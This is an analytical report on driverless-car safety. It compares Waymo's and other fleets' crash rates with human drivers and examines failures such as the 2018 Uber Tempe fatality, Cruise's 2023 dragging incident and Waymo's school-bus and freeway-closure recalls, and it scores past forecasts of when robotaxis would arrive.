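**Freeways.** Waymo's comparison and the institute's both exclude freeways, where 22% of police-reported human crashes in the institute's data occurred. This keeps the comparison fair for city streets but provides no evidence about driving at freeway speeds. The gap has become more important as Waymo has moved onto freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 after some had entered closed freeway lanes. Crash rates include such mistakes only when the car hits something.

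**Deaths.** Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately, which is consistent with the mileage calculations for rare events. At the institute's human rate for city streets, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three were fatal. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15% of the time. The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, unless the rare failures of a driverless car are unusually lethal.

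### Fleets without published mileage

Waymo's results can't be generalized to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* also examined Cruise, which ran driverless cars in San Francisco until October 2023. In that city, Cruise's crash rate was well above that of human ride-hailing drivers, while Waymo's was below it. Both companies had gone through the same permit stages.

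For most other fleets, the federal reports list crashes but not the miles needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues kept ten crashes involving Zoox cars in their analysis. The cars' crash rate would be half the human rate if they had driven 5 million miles, but two and a half times the human rate if they had driven 1 million. Neither rate would describe Zoox's current service, because none of the ten crashes counted as driverless and the company only began offering public rides in 2025.

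Electrek put Tesla's total at 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026. That is too few for a comparison, since human drivers would have had only about 1.5 police-reported crashes over the same distance. Tesla's supervised miles can't be used in place of unsupervised ones.

The American reporting order doesn't apply to robotaxis in Chinese cities. To compare those fleets with human drivers, researchers would need crash reports, driverless mileage and a human crash rate for the same streets. A benchmark from Phoenix or San Francisco would be of little use because traffic and crash reporting differ too much.

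Jang's study uses data on crashes alone and compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. It covers every operator that reports to NHTSA. Among crashes of similar severity, driverless cars had a much smaller share than human drivers of single-vehicle crashes and of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. Cars from companies other than Waymo also seldom struck the vehicle in front, though their numbers were very small. The method can show which types of crash are a problem for a company but not how large the problem is, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

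The severity of a crash is hard to judge from the federal files. Jang found 791 crashes after which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was towed. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving by itself, sometimes only because a sensor is damaged. A researcher who treated every tow as a sign of a severe crash would wrongly conclude that driverless cars are far more prone to severe backing crashes than human drivers are.

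Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report their miles every month, by location and by whether a person supervised the car. This would be the most useful of the changes they propose, because crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, however careful the crash records are. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

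### What a crash record can justify in advance

A good crash record is a reason to trust a fleet in similar driving conditions. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers in each of its five large markets, by between 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, so it is reasonable to expect a similar result in another warm American city. None of the five gets much snow, so the record can't be used to predict how the cars would handle it.

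The overall crash record is also slow to reflect a change in the software. Waymo drove about 100 million of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about 17 million a month. If a faulty update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers for a month, they would have about 50 additional injury crashes, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82% to 77%. A regulator would need monthly figures to notice, though California's quarterly figures help somewhat. Hubbard reports that Waymo had 6.0 collisions of any severity per million miles there in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest rate in seven quarters.

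A company that has never operated without drivers has no driverless crash record. Ordinary injury crashes are common enough to give a first answer within a few million miles, which a pilot can cover. Serious crashes are rarer. Human drivers have 0.21 per million miles, so a new fleet would have to drive 14 million miles without one to show that it is no worse than people. Fifty cars that each drove 150 miles a day would need more than five years to cover that distance.

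## What investigations of failures reveal about earlier testing

Crash rates are slow to reveal a new fault and don't show its cause. Investigators work backwards from a single failure to find out what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, why the car moved as it did, and whether a person could have stepped in. The answers often point to a test the developer could have run beforehand.

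### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

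| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None calculated |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
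| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. She was about 110 metres away at the first detection, and a car at that speed needs about 38 metres to stop if it reacts within half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. But whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated a person steadily crossing the road as a series of new objects. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing.

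When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had added because false alarms were making its cars brake needlessly. Full braking at that point, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed from 39 to about 17 miles per hour. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and in that case the design called only for gentle slowing and an alarm, leaving any further action to the safety driver. The driver had been looking at her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact.

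An ordinary detection test on recorded frames might not have exposed this fault, because the system detected an object in the right place. A test that followed each object for several seconds would have shown the predictions jumping back and forth. Even a single track run with a dummy pushing a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road would probably have exposed both the unstable predictions and the delay. Uber also relied on the safety driver to pay attention but didn't check whether she was doing so, although a camera in the car recorded where she was looking.

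### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked too late to avoid her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) cites the case as an example of how quickly one incident can derail a business.

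Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report of November 2023, and the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise had hired, analysed it in more detail. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is a sensible response to a minor side impact, so the planner's response was appropriate for that classification. The car had also lost track of the woman, although one of its cameras showed her legs. The car moved automatically, without approval from a remote assistant.

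Most collision tests would not have found this fault, because they measure whether the car hits something and how hard. Euro NCAP's child scenario and Waymo's simulated conflicts both work this way. To find it, Cruise would have had to let a test continue after the impact, with a dummy lying under or beside the car. Cruise was also unlikely to find it through ordinary driving. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it had driven only about 5 million miles without drivers. By that estimate, the chance of such a collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%.

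### Waymo and school buses

Drivers in the United States generally must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus signals that the children are clear. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta passed a stopped bus that was unloading children, CBT News reported. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

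Waymo gave its explanation in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars detected the buses and slowed or stopped, but some then drove on too early. Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and moved the car past the bus to clear the road.

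This was a regression, because the features that avoid blocking buses had existed before without causing the problem. Engineers could have found it by running the August release and its predecessor on the same encounters with stopped buses, if each run lasted until the stop arm folded back. Both versions would have passed a run that ended once the car had stopped. A test that counted only collisions would also have missed the regression, since the cars hit nobody.

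Waymo's engineers identified the behavior in October while analyzing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The filing says Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November "following successful validation". By then police had issued at least 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault.

The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It nevertheless announced a safety recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December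 and filed it five days later. The company said the updates had meaningfully improved performance, according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025).

The next documented failure had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026)). Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

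The car had detected the bus, stopped and asked for help, but it drove on after an agent gave it a wrong answer. No test of the driving software alone would have caught this. Waymo could have tested the agents by sending them recorded scenes with known answers. By the 3/r rule, 3,000 correct answers in a row would support an error rate below one in 1,000. The company could also have designed the car to stay stopped after a "No" if its cameras still showed flashing lights, or to get a second opinion before moving.

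In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall remedy had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix. The fix may still have made incidents less frequent, because the period after it is much longer than the period before. Between 25 September and 14 November 2025, Waymo had about one known citation every four days. At that rate, it would have had more than 60 in the roughly nine months of school between the fix and the query. The number of incidents after the fix could be well below that and still exceed the number before it. But the violations continued, and a passenger or a parent would have understood "sufficient" to mean that the fix would end them.

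### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, according to the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026, amended 2 July).

In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking a closed ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking off a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

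All 13 entries happened on only three days. If one car wrongly enters a closed lane, every other car that reaches it with the same software is likely to do the same, so the 13 entries provide less information about different closures than 13 separate failures would. If the first car or a remote assistant can detect the mistake, the company can route the other cars away from the lane.

According to the filing, the cars entered the construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zones. Engineers can test recognition on labelled recordings of cones and closure signs, or by setting out cones on a track. To detect the wrong priority, they need a closed-loop test with two hazards at once, such as a slow lorry ahead and a line of cones beside it, because a car that recognises every cone can still drive between them if its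 planner gives more weight to avoiding the lorry.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. In a statement quoted by The American Bazaar (2026), the company said its cars' handling of freeway construction zones could be better and that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on improvements. The update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. By 29 June, Waymo had installed it on every car capable of driverless operation.

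Waymo stated in its filing that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo robotaxis from its freeways over construction zones*, and Nusca date the return of freeway rides to late July. Waymo usually runs cars empty or with employees before it lets customers ride, so the cars most likely returned on 25 June and paying passengers about a month later.

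The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo's next recall filing, number 26E086, which lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three cars drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo released an update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered coned-off lanes.

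California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, for both rides and testing. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incursions had continued despite the restriction and repairs that followed the events of 18 May. The ban will last until Waymo provides enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Neither Popa nor Nusca gives a number of closures that the cars must handle correctly.

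Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets but continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed the recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Rivers reports that the company had no final remedy and was relying on the freeway pause in the meantime. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", which is a fair description of the filing but understates a fault that had returned after an earlier recall.

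### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system, after four crashes in which a car had entered an area where visibility was poor because of conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles. All four cars had a driver responsible for watching the road, so these were failures of supervised driving and do not belong in a record of driverless crashes.

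NHTSA set out to examine whether the system can detect when its camera images are too poor to rely on, and respond appropriately. This ability is different from detecting pedestrians. A network that receives an image washed out by low sun may report an empty road with high confidence, and the planner will then maintain the car's speed. The driver is supposed to step in but may get no warning and may be looking into the same sun.

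Developers can use recordings to test whether a system responds to poor visibility. They can label each frame with the distance at which a person can still make out an object, then check whether the system slows down or alerts the driver when that distance falls below the car's stopping distance. At 60 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 65 metres to stop. Engineers could also drive into real glare on a track instead of relying on artificial fog or sunlight.

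A driverless car that relies on cameras would need this ability even more, because nobody on board could make up for its absence. Using several types of sensor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The planner also has to react properly to what the sensors detect. Waymo issued another recall because its cars, on faster roads, could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)).

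### Was it perception or planning?

The flooded-lane fault seems to lie in planning, since the cars detected the water. Most of the other cases are harder to assign. In a modular system, engineers can try to locate the fault by replacing the perception output with a correct list of objects and rerunning the scene. The fault was in perception if the car now behaves safely, and in planning otherwise.

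Replaying a failure with perception's output corrected is misleading when fixing either perception or the planner would have prevented it. In Tempe, a stable classification would have let the software predict that Herzberg was about to enter the car's lane. But a planner that slowed for any unidentified object near its lane would also have had time to stop, however often the label changed. The replay would attribute the crash to perception, even though the planner was designed to rely on labels that were visibly unreliable.

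The school-bus fault came from a change in prediction that did harm only in combination with an older planning rule about not blocking buses. Testing the two parts separately could have missed the fault, because engineers could have found that the new predictions were more accurate on average against recorded traffic and that the planning rule was unchanged.

Remembering what the car has seen could also be the job of either perception or planning. Waymo's second recall of 19 November followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until the officer was temporarily hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A perception test on single frames would rightly expect no officer while the officer was hidden, but a human driver would remember the signal to stop. Whether the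 tracker should have kept track of the officer or the planner should have kept the instruction is a design choice, so a company that divides its tests strictly between the two teams may find that neither tests for this.

A pure end-to-end system has no object list for engineers to replace. They can still change the scene, for example by removing the lorry beside the cones, and check whether the car's path changes. This shows what the system reacts to, but not whether it failed to recognise the cones or recognised them and drove through anyway.

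### Has the repair worked?

In the school-bus and freeway cases, Waymo made repairs that it believed would work and then had more incidents of the same kind. Koopman asks in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how anyone can be confident that a company's next announcement of a fix is true.

Engineers usually check a repair by running the new software on the scenes where the old software failed. This check is necessary but weak, because they designed the repair around those scenes. A car that now recognises the closed ramp in Phoenix may still fail at a closure with fewer cones or a different sign. Engineers can strengthen the check by varying each scene in simulation and by setting aside some of the failures until the repair is finished, as they do with a held-out test set.

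Confirming a repair from experience on the road takes longer than companies usually wait. Before the school-bus fix, Waymo's fleet received the 12 known citations over 51 days. By the 3/r rule, the same fleet would need about 13 days without a citation to show that the fix had any effect, and 128 days, not counting school holidays, to show that it had removed nine tenths of the problem. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall 15 days after the company had finished installing the fix. The board had other evidence, including Waymo's own monitoring of events that led to no citation, but so short a period without citations could not have shown much about how well the fix worked.

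Showing that a repair has failed takes much less evidence than showing that it worked. The failure of the 6 November freeway update became apparent in only three days. The June repair may have looked successful for longer, since customers had been back on freeways for about two months before the first incident in the later filing. Two months without a reported incident can mean that the cars handled closures correctly or that they met few difficult ones. To tell which, Waymo would need to count the closures its cars passed safely as well as those they entered.

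Software changes also weaken the evidence from older miles. Koopman asked whether the school-bus behavior was old or new and saw a problem either way. If it was old, Waymo had missed it or left it uncorrected, and if it was new, the miles driven with earlier software had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses. According to Waymo's filing, the fault in the December recall was new. The construction-zone recall, by contrast, covers systems built since March 2022 and is not attributed to a particular release, which suggests that the weakness went unnoticed until the cars had encountered enough closures.

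### Violations without a crash

Waymo's crash rate, which is far below that of human drivers, excludes the school-bus citations and the freeway incidents because none of them involved a collision. Even a car that passes a school bus while a student is crossing is left out if it misses the student. The rate does include collisions that cause only minor injuries, such as the one in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run out from between stopped vehicles (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026)).

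The absence of collisions is also weak evidence that the violations were harmless. Waymo reported 13 freeway incidents in the spring and at least 11 in the autumn. If each had carried a 5% chance of hitting a worker or a vehicle, there would still have been a 29% chance of no collisions in 24 incidents. Even a 12% chance per incident would be compatible with the record at the 95% level. The true limit is higher, because cars that entered the same closure faced the same conditions and so their outcomes were not independent.

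Regulators therefore need a measure of such violations alongside crash rates. Koopman suggests something like the points system for human drivers, in which repeated offences would force a company to suspend operations or exclude certain conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). California's freeway ban had that effect, although the DMV imposed it by judgment rather than by a fixed number of points. A points system would need to adjust for fleet size, because one driver with 12 school-bus citations in two months is plainly dangerous, but a fleet of 3,000 cars with the same total might be better or worse than 3,000 human drivers.

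### How often do such failures happen?

Case reports can't settle that comparison because they count failures but not how often the same failure could have happened. Nineteen violations in Austin would be alarming if Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses, and much less so if they had met 100,000. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the filing gives neither that rate nor Waymo's own. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, Koopman estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, but the gap could be considerably smaller or larger depending on the true number of encounters.

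The number of recorded failures also depends on how they are detected. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, while reports in Atlanta depend on someone noticing a robotaxi commit a violation. This difference may explain why Austin recorded 19 violations and Atlanta six. Publicity also raises the count, since school officials who have read about the problem will review their recordings more carefully. Some of the incidents after Waymo's fix may have been found for that reason.

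The cases also can't be used to compare robotaxis with human drivers. At the bus stop in Austin, five human drivers and one Waymo car illegally passed the bus. These counts are not evidence that Waymo cars drive better, because NTSB examined the stop on account of the Waymo car. It would not have opened the same investigation if the Waymo car had waited, whether or not the human drivers had.

Waymo could supply most of the missing figures from its own logs, which cover every trip, not just those that ended in a citation. For each city and software version, it would have to count the stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed illegally. Austin's cameras could then provide an independent check on the counts.

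## Predictions of driverless cars compared with what happened

A developer that knows how far its cars are from being safe should be able to estimate roughly when they will be ready. Past forecasts therefore test how well the industry understands its own systems. Most of the famous forecasts were wrong, some by many years, but the size of the error depends on what the forecaster promised.

### Milestones that forecasts confuse

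A claim that self-driving cars will arrive by a certain year could refer to any of these:

| Milestone | First reached in the United States |
|---|---|
| A drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel | 2015, by Google in Austin |
| A driverless taxi service open to the public in one city | 2020, by Waymo in Phoenix |
| Such a service in ten or more cities | 2026, by Waymo |
| A privately owned car that needs no supervision | Not yet |
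| A car that can drive anywhere a person can | Not yet |

Level 3 cars come close to a private car without supervision, but a person still has to be ready to take over.

Self-driving vehicles were demonstrated long before the public could ride in them. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a Carnegie Mellon University truck was already driving itself on roads in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy got a ride around Palo Alto through a friend at Google's self-driving project. He remembers the ride as perfect, and he thought at the time that the product was very close. Driverless rides became available to the public about six years later.

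People also disagree about whether a car is driverless if remote staff can help it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that in 2018 "driverless" meant a car needed no human input beyond a destination. By that definition, no American robotaxi service has ever qualified, because all of them use remote staff. SAE International's Level 4 allows remote assistance, so Waymo's service counts by that standard.

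### Famous forecasts and their results

The table scores each forecast against the milestone it named. Delays run to December 2026 where the milestone is still ahead.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012: ordinary people will experience the technology within five years | 2017 | Public driverless rides in Phoenix in 2020 | 3 years |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Tesla's private cars still need supervision | 9 years so far |
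| Ford, 2016: a high-volume driverless car in a ride service | 2021 | Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 | Abandoned |
| General Motors, 2017: robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022 and closed in 2024 | 3 years for one city, never at scale |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | 4,488 cars and about 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 | 4 years so far |
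| Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Far fewer in 2026 | 6 years so far |
| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Both opened in 2025 | None |
| Musk, 2025: robotaxis in six more cities | 2025 | None by the deadline, Dallas in 2026 | Up to a year for Dallas |
| Brooks, 2018: no taxi service with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | 2032 or later | San Francisco by 2024 | 8 years early |

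Some of these scores depend on the wording of the prediction. In April 2017, Waymo began giving rides to selected families in Phoenix with a safety driver in the car. If that is what Brin meant by experiencing the technology, he was right. Waymo's 2018 figure was an upper limit ("up to"), so the company could fall far short of it without breaking a promise. But anyone who planned around that figure would have expected about 14 times as many trips as Waymo provides today, four years sooner.

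Tesla's recent predictions test its judgment better than its older ones, because they looked only months ahead and concerned a service that already existed. Brooks reports that Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October, Musk said there would be 500 in the city by the end of the year. By November, the plan was to double the fleet to about 60. The October forecast, made less than three months ahead, was therefore about eight times too high even if Tesla met its revised plan.

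Brooks also keeps a list of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reading none had come true by then. The list is strong evidence of a shared bias. If each forecast had been as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, and their errors had been independent, the chance of all 18 being too optimistic would have been one in 262,144. But the errors were not independent. If the whole industry underestimated how hard driving is, that one mistake would have made every forecast too optimistic, so the list is not strong evidence of 18 separate misjudgments.

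Lists like the one above also overstate how bad forecasts usually are. Journalists and critics remember the bold dates that famous companies missed, but nobody compiles the modest forecasts that companies met, such as Waymo's forecast of two new cities in 2025. Most entries in the list above are there because they were famous, and companies that declined to give a date are missing. A fair error rate would require collecting every dated forecast from a given year, such as 2016, before anyone knew the results.

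Surveys avoid part of this problem because the researchers publish the answers whatever happens later. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would outperform people at various tasks. The median forecast for driving a truck, from a survey with 352 responses, was 2027. That date is still a year away and looks much more sensible than the carmakers' targets. However, only about a fifth of those invited replied, and probably few of them specialized in vehicles. The question was also about ability, so a truck that drives well but costs too much to run would count.

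### A sceptic's scored predictions

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He had worked in AI and robotics for four decades and had run a robot manufacturer, and many readers thought him very pessimistic. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. In shortened form, these are the ones that matter most here:

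| Prediction | No earlier than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane where driverless cars travel fast and close together | 2024 | Correct, with no such lane planned in January 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Correct, since Waymo passed 10 in 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open |
| Taxis with free choice of stops in one major US city | 2032 | Too cautious by 8 years |

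This is a much better record than the executives', partly because of the form of the predictions. Someone who says "no earlier than 2024" is right if the event happens in 2024, in 2060 or never. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date, as it did with the 2032 prediction. Giving a latest date as well would be more informative. Brooks did this for one prediction about driverless cars, that a major city will ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031.

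Brooks concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he had expected no earlier than 2032. He does not give Waymo full credit, because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would. Counting the suburbs of Phoenix, where Waymo opened in 2020, would increase the error in his prediction to 12 years.

Events have already cast doubt on Brooks's newer predictions. In March 2025 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and that "no one else matters". In January 2026 he added that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a car without a steering wheel. Tesla began commercial service with that car, the Cybercab, eight months later. The service is small and may yet fail, but his forecast about timing was as wrong as many of those he criticises.

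### What is on the road now

Waymo took eleven years, from 2009 to 2020, to open a driverless service to the public in one metropolitan area, and another five to reach five US cities. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports 14 cities at the start of September 2026, and *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports 15 by late October, so the company added about ten in ten months.

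Waymo's ridership grew along with its service area. Hong reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. In November, it gave about half a million a week. Most of the rides are in California, where Hubbard reports about 357,000 a week in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

Growth has been uneven, however. California's weekly rides fell to around 288,000 in July and August, and the September figure was only about 8% above April's peak. Waymo's cars began to return gradually to the freeways at the end of July, after more than two months off them, but left again in November. A straight-line forecast from 2025's growth would have missed both interruptions.

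Tesla's robotaxi service is smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. In August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could say only that the Austin cars appeared to be running without human monitors. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's total unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September. For one week in October, Tesla's cars drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, and Musk declared victory, but Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Waymo was still driving seven times as far each week nationally.

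On 2 December, Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't explain whether this includes supervised driving. Waymo covered about 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. At a seventh of that rate, the total for the 13 weeks since early September would be about 7 million miles. Most of Tesla's total could therefore be recent robotaxi driving, but we can't tell from this estimate whether a person was supervising.

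Zoox runs a limited service in Las Vegas and San Francisco. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in its best week in the autumn of 2025, which put it close to Waymo's scale at the time. Driverless trucks are well behind. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

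### Why each "nine" takes so long

Karpathy's explanation for the delay is what he calls a march of nines. A car that works 90% of the time has one nine, a car that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience, each further nine takes about the same amount of work. If one nine takes T years, then t years after a demonstration with failure rate f, the failure rate is

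f × 10^(−t/T).

Suppose a demonstration car completes 90% of its ten-mile trips, so it fails about once every 100 miles. American drivers are involved in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles. To fail no more often than drivers crash, the car must improve by a factor of 3,000, which is about three and a half "nines", or tenfold reductions in failures. Karpathy told Patel that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years. At that pace, the improvement would take six to nine years.

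This loosely matches the six years Waymo took to get from Karpathy's perfect ride to public service in Phoenix. However, an unfinished trip is rarely a crash, Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his team had achieved, and Tesla's pace need not be Waymo's. The calculation is more useful for showing how an honest observer can underestimate the remaining work. A car that completes 90% of its trips after five years of work still has most of the work ahead if it needs four or five nines, but someone watching it will naturally assume that only a tenth is left.

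Karpathy doesn't explain why each nine should take the same effort. Failures become ten times rarer with every nine, so engineers must drive ten times as many miles to find the same number. A developer can keep up only if its fleet grows tenfold with each nine or if it finds failures in some other way, such as simulation. Waymo's driverless total grew from 7.1 million miles in October 2023 to 271 million in June 2026, a tenfold increase every 1.7 years. That would be fast enough for the pace Karpathy describes, but at a steeply rising cost. If the long tail is heavy enough, even ten times the mileage would not be enough to reach another nine.

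### Rare situations at the scale of a fleet

A larger fleet also creates problems that a small one never had. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. In a statement that Brooks quotes, the company said that the outage caused a spike in these requests and that the resulting delays added to congestion. Stationary Waymos blocked many junctions, and the company paused its service.

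Asking for confirmation was a sensible precaution in the early fleet, and it had worked in smaller outages. The system could fail even if every car read the traffic lights correctly, so a car tested alone at a dark signal would have passed. The failure shows forecasters that expanding from one city to twenty takes more than buying more cars.

Remote help is also a continuing cost. Brooks writes that robotaxis are believed to need it every few miles, and Karpathy suspects that companies have moved the driver out of sight more than removed him. The best public figures suggest a lower rate than Brooks describes. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and 4 per 100 rides. This count may leave out help that cars received without stopping. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so there is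 no sign yet that the cars are starting to need less help.

Newer AI may make some rare situations easier to handle. Patel suggested to Karpathy that developers spent much of the past decade on basic perception and common sense, which current models increasingly learn from general training, so taking a car to a new city might be hard but not take ten years. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because the models still have many gaps. Waymo's ten new cities in ten months support Patel's narrower point about expanding to new cities, although most of them have mild winters and Waymo has said little about regular service in snow.

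### Other explanations for the delay

Showing statistically that driverless cars are safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo didn't attempt this before it opened its driverless service in 2020, so the mileage required can't explain why the service arrived later than predicted. The safety record Waymo published that year covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators. The company relied instead on simulation, track tests and its own review, which also took time.

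**Regulation.** Permits have delayed companies by months in some places. They don't explain delays of several years well, because developers could choose places with few rules. Waymo opened first in Arizona, which had few requirements, and still took eleven years. Tesla put employees in its Austin cars in 2025, although Texas did not yet require a permit for driverless operation. Dallas and Houston, two of the six cities on Tesla's list, are also in Texas, although Brooks says that Tesla apparently couldn't get permits for the six.

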